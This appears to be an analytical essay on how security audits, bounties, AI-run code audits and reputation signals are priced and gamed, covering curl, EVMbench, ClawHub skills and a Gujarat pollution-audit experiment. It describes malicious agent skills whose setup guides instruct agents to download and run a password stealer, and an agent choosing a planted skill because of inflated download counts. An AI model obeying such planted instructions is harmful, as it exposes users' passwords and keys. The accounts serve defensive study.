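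Severity ratings can shift large sums of money. If the judge in the earlier example reclassified flaw A as medium, its finder's prize would fall from $47,200 to about $15,500, and everybody else's would rise. Most clients would pay the same either way, but a client with a refundable pool would save 96% of it if no flaw ended up as high or medium. Independent judges are therefore important. Sherlock's judges ignored how likely an attack was when rating a flaw, so a "high" rating describes only how bad the damage could be.

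A client cannot easily refuse to pay a contest prize, because Sherlock collects the full fee about three days before the contest begins. In a bounty, the researcher reports the flaw before the project pays. Sherlock expects disputes about payment to be fairly common, and its own judge decides them first. Sherlock admits that this judge may be biased, since the platform earns its fee only if the project pays. Either side can appeal to Sherlock's claims committee for $1,000, and then to a vote by token holders for about $15,000. The second appeal would cost more than a typical medium-severity reward, which is $4,600. A project can also stop replying, in which case Sherlock would eventually remove it from the platform and might try to enforce the contract.

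### When nobody looked

samczsun, in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, calls bounties a "passive security measure", because they work only if a skilled person decides to look. A project hires an auditor to look. An invented example shows how much this matters to a buyer. Suppose 30% of projects have a critical flaw, and a skilled researcher who examines the code has a 20% chance of finding it. If ten researchers independently examine a project and find nothing, the chance that it has a flaw falls to about 4%. If nobody examines it, the chance stays at 30%. A buyer who thinks these two cases equally likely should put it at about 19%.

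Buyers rarely learn how many people searched for flaws. Immunefi has more than 92,000 registered researchers, but even if each of the 837 valid reports in early 2026 came from a different person, fewer than 1% of those researchers submitted one. The rest may have searched hard or not at all. A long-running bounty programme provides some evidence of effort. Immunefi found that 93.9% of its programmes that had run for at least five years had paid for a critical flaw. Those are probably larger projects than average, and Immunefi sells bounty programmes, but the figure suggests that a lack of critical reports in a young programme is weak evidence of security.

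The size of a prize pool roughly limits how many hours researchers will work for it. If they want to earn $100 an hour on average, a $13,500 pool will attract about 135 hours of work, and a $550,000 pool about 5,500. Individual rewards are very uneven. One researcher won over $500,000 from a $1.1 million pool (Runtime Verification), so beginners may get little for weeks of work. If the pool is refundable, researchers also risk earning little or nothing when the code is sound. They will therefore prefer code that has not already had a careful audit, which leaves well-prepared projects with fewer reviewers.

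Sherlock dealt with this partly by paying one senior researcher in each contest a fixed $7,500 to $12,500 a week, less a quarter if they finished outside the top ten. This meant at least one capable person had to look at the code and had a reason to look hard. A sponsor could also plant a harmless flaw in the code and see whether anybody reported it. If nobody did, the contest would be little evidence that the code was sound.

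In August 2026 Sherlock reported on a review of code for the Polygon blockchain by more than 200 participants, both people and AI systems. No single approach came close to finding all the flaws the group found together, and the group may have missed others.

### Contracts for a free skill

The author of a free agent skill has no budget for any of this. Even at $13,500 each, contests for the 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June 2026 would cost about $880 million. A registry or an AI company could perhaps pay $1.35 million for contests on the hundred most popular skills.

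A registry could more cheaply offer a bounty for reports of malicious skills. At $500 each, bounties for the 824 that Koi found by February 2026 would have cost $412,000. But an attacker could publish a malicious skill under one name and report it under another. Smart-contract projects are less exposed to this fraud because they pay for flaws in their own code, though an employee could still plant one. The registry could instead ask each author for a small refundable deposit and give it to whoever shows that the skill is malicious. Attackers who reported their own skills would only get their own money back. A $20 deposit would have cost the ClawHavoc attackers $6,700 for their 335 skills. That might not have stopped them, but it would have given others a reason to look for malicious skills. Some honest authors would probably rather publish elsewhere than pay a deposit.

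Rewards are also harder to set for skills. A blockchain shows how much money a flawed contract holds, so a project can offer 10% of the amount at risk. Nobody can easily say what a stolen password is worth, or how many users lost one. A registry would have to set fixed rewards, perhaps based on what the skill could access on a user's machine.

Cover has a similar problem, because users have to prove their losses. Nexus Mutual asked Euler's users to prove which accounts had lost money and how much. Someone whose email account was broken into months after they installed twenty skills could seldom prove which skill caused it. A scanning company could avoid this problem by promising a fixed sum to the first person who shows that it passed a malicious skill. The skill's text would usually be enough evidence, and nobody would have to measure a user's loss.

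Suppose the company promised $1,000 for each malicious skill it missed and, as in the earlier scanner figures, scanned 98,380 skills, of which 157 were malicious. If it missed 7% of those, it would owe $11,000, or about 12 cents for each skill it passed. If it missed 71%, it would owe about $111,000, or $1.15 per pass. A company that knew its scanner was poor would expect the promise to cost it more, so buyers could treat a company's willingness to make the promise as some evidence that its scanner was good.

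The promise would need the same protection against fraud as a bounty, since an attacker could write a skill just to collect the $1,000. One campaign could also produce many claims at once. A scanner that missed one of the 335 ClawHavoc skills would probably have missed most of the others, and could have owed up to $335,000. A small scanning company would have to cap its total payout, as Sherlock did, and buyers would need to know the cap to judge how much the company was risking.

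## Audits carried out by AI models

AI models can now read a program's code for a few dollars, so an auditor has little reason to skip the inspection. The best model in a 2026 test found about two thirds of the serious flaws that human reviewers had found in the same programs. But the models also report many things that are not serious flaws, and a person may need hours to deal with each report. This work now accounts for most of the cost of a careful AI audit.

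### What a run costs

In December 2025 Anthropic published a test in which AI agents examined 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Working in simulation, the agents found two new flaws and wrote attacks that would have stolen $3,694. The run on OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. Ordinary software can be almost as cheap to examine. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites RepoAudit, an AI system that averaged $2.54 and 26 minutes per project.

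The test on live contracts does not show how thorough the agents were, because nobody knows how many flaws the 2,849 contracts contained.

### How many known flaws the models find

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm introduced EVMbench in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*). It tests agents on code whose flaws are already known, taken from 40 past smart-contract audits, mostly contests on Code4rena. An agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report, and another model checks whether the report identifies the project's serious flaws, which total 120 across the set. The best agent at the time found 45.6% of them. A few weeks later, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the test in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* with 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software. The best score was 47.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

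Scores then rose quickly. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models available at the end of May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of the flaws on its own and 80.8% with access to 83 public agent skills for auditing. Claude Opus 4.8 found 51.7% without the skills and barely more with access to them, because it never opened one. Newer models probably do better.

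These scores may be inflated, because about 36 of the 40 audits took place before August 2025 and the models may have read the published results during training. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%), a higher rate than on the old audits. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the scores, though flaws that thieves have already used may be easier to find than the average contest flaw.

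A simple count also doesn't show which flaws the models find. The flaws Opus 4.8 found on its own carried only 26% of the contests' prize money, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 with skills. Contests pay most for severe flaws that few people report, so Opus 4.8 probably did best on flaws that many people had noticed. Some of the benchmark's answers may also be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, found at least four flaws in the benchmark that are rated high severity but can't be exploited in practice.

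### Finding a flaw and proving it

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build a working attack, called an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on how well Claude Mythos Preview does both. Anthropic gave this model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure important software. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend.

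Its gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have just searched much harder. Epoch AI concludes that the main practical gains are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it.

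### The hours spent sorting reports

EVMbench does not penalise false alarms, but Gao and colleagues counted how many of each agent's reports matched a known flaw. The table uses their counts to estimate the human time needed, assuming that a skilled reviewer spends two hours on each report and charges $100 an hour.

| Model | Known flaws found | Reports that match a known flaw | Sorting time per audit | Sorting cost per known flaw found |
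|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with audit skills | 80.8% | 33.1% | 14.7 hours | $604 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 28.8% | 13.7 hours | $694 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 27.6% | 8.5 hours | $723 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 20.1% | 15.4 hours | $994 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.0% | 12.1% | 14.9 hours | $1,656 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.3% | 8.8% | 19.4 hours | $2,276 |

If a run costs $10, about four times RepoAudit's average, an audit with GPT-5.5 alone costs $1,380, of which $1,370 pays for sorting its reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, may be cheaper to run, but sorting its reports costs more than three times as much per flaw found, so using a cheaper model can make an audit more expensive.

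These figures probably overstate the waste, because a report that matches no known flaw may be correct. OpenAI says it cannot reliably tell whether such a report is a false alarm or describes a flaw that human reviewers missed.

Sorting also gives auditors a reason to cheat again. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 2% chance of being caught, a fee of about $36 is enough to make honesty worthwhile for an auditor who only has to run the model. An auditor who has promised to sort the results needs about $5,000, the starting price of several better-known smart-contract auditors in 2023. A buyer who pays $50 for an AI audit should therefore expect an unsorted list of reports.

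### What happened to curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented what sorting reports costs in practice. In September 2025 a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week. Each took from hours to several days and usually occupied several people, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

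curl used to pay for valid reports. During 2025 people began using AI models to send reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 because of these junk reports, as Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, explains, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out any reward.

The number of reports kept rising anyway. By April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, roughly the level before AI reports became common. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The end of the bounty may have put off people who sent junk for money, but better models must explain part of the change, since every report in the previous few months had involved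 AI.

Accurate reports take longer to assess than nonsense. In May, when curl was receiving more than one a day, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before (quoted in Willison, 2026). In late October about ten arrived each day for several days, and sorting them took most of a week, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). At two hours each, ten reports a day would occupy two or three people full time. The curl project then decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, partly so that others could help.

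On 5 November Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. If each claim took two hours to check, the team would have spent 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability.

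The reports were useful to curl because 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. A customer who wanted to know whether curl was safe would have learned much less from the number 45. curl had also recently raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowered the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities.

The scanner supplied a way to reproduce each problem, but this did not show whether the problem mattered for security. That is easier to judge for smart contracts. If an exploit takes money from a simulated copy of the contract, the flaw is real and serious, and nobody needs to debate it. Reports on agent skills are more like those on curl, because whether a skill's use of a password is dangerous depends on what the skill is for.

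### Buyers who repeat the audit

Anyone who has a component's code can have a model audit it for a few dollars, so a buyer can check an auditor's work instead of trusting it. Outsiders already audit curl this way, and the project received hundreds of AI-assisted reports within a few months. Most buyers would find this harder. The developer of an MCP server may run it on private machines and never release the code, and many customers could not judge the audit reports if they had them.

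Having each buyer repeat the whole audit would also be wasteful. If 100 buyers each spent $1,380 running the model and sorting the results, they would pay $138,000 for an answer that one trusted auditor could provide for $1,380. Auditors could instead publish every report the model made, with a reason for each one they dismissed. A buyer could then rerun the model for $10 and look only for serious reports missing from the auditor's list.

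Even occasional checks of this kind could lower the minimum fee needed to keep an auditor honest. If they raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 20%, that fee would fall from about $5,000 to about $1,740 for the $1,380 audit. A single missing report would prove nothing, because the same model can report different things on different runs. Repeated omissions of serious reports would be harder for an auditor to explain.

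### Attackers with the same models

Attackers can run the same models, and they need only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. They also avoid most of the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms, because they can try each exploit on a copy of the contract and discard the ones that fail. In Anthropic's simulation, an attacker using GPT-5 would have earned only $218 more than the model cost to run. But when the researchers tested models on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, the agents wrote exploits worth $4.6 million.

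Those results come from simulations, and results on fresh cases have been mixed. Peng and colleagues gave five agents up to six hours on each of their 22 recent thefts, and none produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent recognised most of the flaws. The agents' models date from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview later scored 100% on Anthropic's collection of 405 robbed contracts, according to Epoch AI, but it had several attempts at each one, and many of the thefts were public before it was trained.

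curl offers indirect evidence that attackers could find the same flaws as defenders. Several people often run the same tools and send in the same flaw, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Whatever one of them can report, another could keep and use.

Developers have the advantage of being able to audit new code before anyone else sees it. They lose this advantage when a better model comes out, because everyone can then search the old code at the same time. Anthropic released Mythos Preview early to selected organisations to try to give defenders a head start. Buyers should therefore want to know which model carried out an audit and when, since passing an audit by last year's model is weak evidence that attackers using newer models won't find flaws.

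### Flaws that every model misses

There is fairly strong evidence that AI agents tend to miss the same flaws. Peng and colleagues ran eight agents on the 22 recent thefts. If the agents had missed flaws independently, all eight would have missed only about one case in 300, but they all missed four of the 22. The best agent missed 35% of the flaws it was graded on, and combining all eight would still have left 18% undetected.

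Half of the eight agents used the same OpenAI model at different settings, which explains some of the overlap. Some flaws are also hard for everyone to find, including the human auditors who missed the one in Euler. But a larger group of agents also missed the same flaws. All 26 combinations in the main test missed both flaws in the Sequence project, and Opus 4.6 described the part of the code containing one of them as secure. Two audit badges from firms that use similar models may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

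Different software around the model can help. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and sent 29 reports, and curl accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts this to promote AISLE's product, but curl's maintainers judged the reports, and Stenberg had published the empty results first.

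By October, AISLE had found more flaws in curl than any other group, with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the company's skilled staff as well as its AI tools. Two leading AI companies had reported no flaws in curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, when at least six remained undiscovered, so a clean report is not proof that a program is free of flaws.

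### Which model actually ran

The buyer of an AI audit usually cannot see which model produced it. An auditor could advertise an expensive model, run a cheap one and keep the difference. On EVMbench, using the cheaper model could halve the share of flaws found, though the report might be just as long.

The evidence of such cheating concerns companies that resell access to AI models, not auditors. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) finds widespread model substitution among the resellers it examined. One service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small, cheap model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes similar undisclosed downgrades at services that route requests to several companies' models. An honest auditor who buys access through such a reseller could therefore run the wrong model without knowing.

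A reseller's customers can test whether it is serving the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that sends 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in fees and compares the replies with what the advertised model would be likely to write. When a reseller used a different model for one request in ten, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The trials used models that anyone can download, and the customer needs some computing power to score the replies.

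The buyer of a finished audit gets only a report and has no service to send 200 requests to. Even a reputable provider may leave out the details. Stenberg, for example, does not think Anthropic says which model its free scanner uses or how often it rescans a project. Auditors could remove much of the doubt by running the model through the customer's own account with the model's maker, so the customer's bill shows which model ran and how much work it did.

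## Stars, downloads and portable trust scores

Buyers who can judge neither a skill nor its auditor could rely on earlier users' experiences. This requires no inspection, but it works only if sellers keep the same name for a long time and feedback comes from real users who notice and report harm. Agent skills don't fully meet any of these conditions, so their stars and download counts are easy to exploit. Newer services offer signed credentials and shared scores instead, but the largest of them is full of suspect ratings.

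### Why users seldom warn each other

A week-old GitHub account was enough to publish on ClawHub when the first attacks came. Unit 42 later found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Unit 42 says OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, but a ban sets an attacker back little more than the wait for another account. More than three quarters of ClawHub's skills have no stars or comments.

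The hardest problem is that victims seldom know which skill caused the theft. This would also make most insurance claims fail. One password-stealing program that spread through skills in July 2026 looked for up to 127 files where developers keep passwords and access keys. It sent off what it found, and the command that had started the program then deleted it.

Suppose 10,000 people install a skill that works but also steals from its users. If 5% of them discover a theft, a tenth of those trace it to the right skill, and half of those post a warning, there will be 25 warnings. If 2% of all users star the skill because it works, it will have 200 stars.

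### Copied skills that turned malicious

The July program came from someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose real GitHub organisation is paperclipai. On 2 July the attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai and copied the whole project into it, including its skills. By 5 July the copies, which were still clean, had appeared on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

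On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run the password stealer. The main file of each skill still described an ordinary task, and an agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. That day the family of six skills was eighth on the skills.sh trending list, with 46,600 installs. By 2 August total installs had passed 1.7 million.

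Nobody knows how many people lost passwords. Zenity Labs stresses that skills.sh counts installs, not people, and that the total adds up several skills that often refer to one another. Some of these skills had counters near 300,000, so the total is consistent with about 300,000 installations of the whole family. Some of those installations may have been automatic or repeated, and an agent that never opened the setup guide would not have followed its instructions.

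The same attacker also published two infected packages on PyPI, and outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, so the delay was in finding them. Popularity did not help, because the install counts still included installs from before the attacker changed the skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that somebody seemed to be reserving for later attacks.

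### Inflated downloads and bought stars

Download counts can also be false from the start. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes how anyone could raise a ClawHub skill's count by calling a function that ClawHub's developers had left open by mistake. Silverfort published a test skill for managing Outlook email, requested more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes had the top skill in its category. The skill then ran about 3,900 times in six days, in over 50 cities. It sent Silverfort only a username and a network name, but a real attacker could have taken much more. Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted one, citing its high score, which depended partly on downloads.

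OpenClaw fixed the fault within a day of Silverfort's report in March 2026. The proper route counted one download per hour from each internet address or user. That limit slows cheating, but somebody with 100 addresses could still add 2,400 downloads a day and reach 20,000 in just over a week. Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had pushed a backdoored test skill past 4,000 downloads through a similar gap before Silverfort's test.

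Even honest counts are weak predictors of a skill's future. Xiong and Zhang found that 10% of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of all downloads. They also checked which skills listed in June were still listed in July. The link between downloads and staying listed reversed when they looked only at skills created before the March cutoff.

Many developers use GitHub stars to choose software, and there is a black market in them. The largest count of fake stars is in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024). He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. They looked for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 projects that seemed to have run a campaign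 to get them. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had such a campaign.

Some of these projects may be innocent, since the method detects unusual patterns, not payments. But GitHub or the owners had since deleted 90% of them, compared with 5% of similar projects, and the names of the deleted ones suggest that many were malware posing as pirated software or game cheats.

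Buying stars seems to be a poor long-term strategy for an honest project. According to estimates by He and colleagues, fake stars attract some real ones for two months, about a fifth as many as real stars would, and are associated with fewer real stars afterwards. The long-term effect would not matter to most buyers, because 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

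### Signed credentials and consensus scores

Several newer services offer agents more formal ratings than stars. The Swiss company MolTrust advertises a free eight-point audit of any skill, followed by a signed credential for $5 that other agents can check for free. In the example in MolTrust's *How to Audit Your AI Agent's Skills in 30 Seconds* (2026), the customer sends the skill's name, a one-line description and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file that can't be used to reconstruct its contents. In the sample reply, the skill passes all eight checks, including resistance to planted instructions, which MolTrust could not have tested unless it obtained the files some other way.

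The signature proves that MolTrust issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't improve the quality of the audit. MolTrust's article doesn't mention any deposit that the company would lose over a bad credential, or any way to challenge a credential.

AgentAudit's scores combine automated analysis with community reviews, and several reviewers must agree before it raises a critical flag, according to ecap0 in *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Security Audit*. Reviewers gain influence as they submit audits, and package authors can display a badge with the current score. Everything is free and public, so outsiders can check the reasoning behind a flag. The article calls the reviewers verified but does not explain how, and it mentions no stake. In its sample result, 12 auditors have reviewed a package that scores 94 out of 100, which is much less reassuring if one person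 controls several of the 12 accounts.

### ERC-8004, step by step

The most ambitious scheme is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain proposed in August 2025. It is for agents that sell services, not for skills, but it tackles the same problem of choosing among strangers. It defines three public registries, for agents' identities, feedback and independent validation of their work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

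An agent's owner pays a small network fee to register the agent. The registry issues a token that represents the agent and can point to a file describing its services. The owner can sell this token and the ratings transfer with it, so a good record may reflect the previous owner's work.

A client can then rate the agent by submitting a number and up to two labels, such as "trust" or "uptime". The agent's owner and operators may not rate it, but any other account may, without proof of having used or paid for the service. The early drafts required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, which would have blocked some junk ratings but also let a dishonest agent authorise only friendly reviewers.

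There is no official score. Users choose which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the average. Reviewers stake nothing, so a false rating costs them only the network fee. A reviewer can withdraw an unfair rating and anyone can attach a reply, but nobody else can remove it.

The validation registry is meant for higher-stakes tasks. For example, a validator could repeat an agent's work and lose a deposit for a wrong answer, although the standard leaves such penalties to others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and the registry was not yet running on any of them.

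### Who left the ratings

The same study collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers who look like part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
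| Rated agents left with no rating once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as linked if their accounts' first money came from the same source. This method could also link strangers who first withdrew money from the same exchange, so the shares may be too high. But large groups of linked accounts also gave the same scores with the same labels across long lists of agents, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

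The averages are also easy to distort, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. Even if the registry capped each rating at 100, one rating of 100 would raise the typical agent's score above 90.

Two other studies of Ethereum describe an agent registry with little real activity. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 394 owners registered the first 10,000 agents in under eight hours, and that one account wrote 645 of the agents' 980 ratings. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents were inactive by June. Much real work may happen off the blockchain, where these studies could not measure it, but the ratings would not help a buyer find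 it.

Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-8004* acknowledges that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation, and relies on others to build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet. They recommend requiring proof of a transaction, replacing the mean rating with a median or similar measure, and limiting the influence of each person instead of each account.

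### A seller who starts again

Most proposed remedies would make fake ratings more expensive. It is harder to stop a seller who gets caught and comes back under a new name.

A deposit passes this test in principle, because the seller has to pay it again for each name. Suppose an attacker expects to make $1,000 from a malicious skill, and a registry catches one in five in time to keep the deposit. The deposit has to exceed $5,000 to make the attack unprofitable. At 5% interest, locking up $5,000 costs an honest author $250 a year, which is a lot for someone giving a skill away. If skills.sh had taken deposits and returned them two weeks after a skill was first listed, the Paperclip attacker would have had the money back on 19 July, two weeks before anyone stopped the campaign. The holding period would also have to restart whenever a skill changed.

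Verified identity makes a new name harder to get. It would also have shown users that getpaperclipai was not Paperclip, if they had looked. But a caught seller, like a disgraced auditor, loses no more than the cost of starting again, which might be $100 for a stolen or rented identity. Verification also doesn't help when somebody takes over an honest developer's account. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, would make penalties follow an agent across blockchains even if it cut its links to them. That would stop the agent from shedding its record, but its owner could still register a new agent.

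Giving more weight to reviewers who have been right before works well against crowds of new accounts, since 10,000 accounts with no history would have no influence. But a reviewer who approves everything is right 92% of the time on a registry where 1 skill in 13 is malicious, and 99.8% of the time where 1 in 630 is. Reviewers should therefore gain weight mainly by catching malicious skills that others missed. Weighting reviewers also doesn't stop attackers from returning as sellers under new accounts, where they look just like honest newcomers. Distrusting all newcomers would penalise the honest ones, and the Paperclip attacker needed only nine days to go from a new account to the trending list.

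Zhang and colleagues try to limit losses without predicting who is honest. In AgentValve, each agent sets how much it will risk on others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these allowances connects the payer to the seller. If two honest agents each allow a dishonest one $10, they risk at most $20 in total, even if it invents thousands of partners to vouch for it. New sellers pay a fee to join. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents.

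This suits paid services better than free skills, because victims of a malicious skill lose passwords rather than a payment of known size. The nearest equivalent for a skill would be to run it without access to passwords or the network until it has earned more trust, though an attacker could wait until then to do harm.

### Where reputation has worked

Reputation works best where someone competent soon finds out whether the seller did a good job. A buyer on a marketplace such as eBay knows whether the right parcel arrived. Similarly, the security auditor AISLE has a good reputation with curl because curl's maintainers confirmed flaws it reported. If AISLE began sending junk, the maintainers would notice within days, and AISLE would lose the credit it has built up if it started again under a new name.

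Signals that are harder to fake are also more reliable than stars. Of the 18,617 projects with suspected star campaigns, only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending list, which He and colleagues take as a sign that GitHub's ranking filters out most fakes. The archive covers only five programming languages, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. They also found 738 published packages linked to projects with fake stars, and about 70% of these had no other package that depended on them. Persuading other developers to build on a package is harder than buying stars from 50 accounts, although attackers could publish dependent packages of their own if registries began to rank packages by how many others depend on them.

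The attacker behind the Paperclip campaign copied that project because people already trusted it. Users had reason to trust the real developers, who could lose them by shipping something harmful. Anyone who followed a link from the genuine project would have got the genuine skills. The install counter on skills.sh made the copies look popular too, but it didn't show who had made them.

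## Experiments that changed who hires and pays the auditor

People who live near a factory usually cannot tell what comes out of its pipes, so reputation does little to keep factories clean, just as it does little to keep skills safe. Governments require inspections instead, and often let the factory choose and pay the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers stopped half of a group of polluting plants from choosing their own inspectors. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% at those plants, and they polluted less.

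### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Plants with a high potential to pollute must hire a certified private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

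The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have such an audit in two regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed system, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

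Near the end, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just inside the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The back-checkers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the reform. Auditors under the reform still shaded some results, putting 39% of plants just inside the dust limit when the back-checkers found 14% there.

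Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants they were randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that supported the work, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that these extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had records of violations.

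The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

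### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test the parts separately.

When the bonus for accuracy was added a year later, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also a hint that back-checks worked on their own. After the researchers began back-checking plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately at those plants if one of their audits there had recently been back-checked.

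Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor an extra $520 per audit, while the average fee rose by only $420. An auditor who kept inventing readings could have collected the higher fee and saved the $520. In the earlier illustrative model, with a discount factor of 0.95, an auditor who can save $520 out of a $900 fee stays honest only if the yearly chance of exposure is above about 7%. Back-checks on a fifth of the readings could plausibly make exposure that likely.

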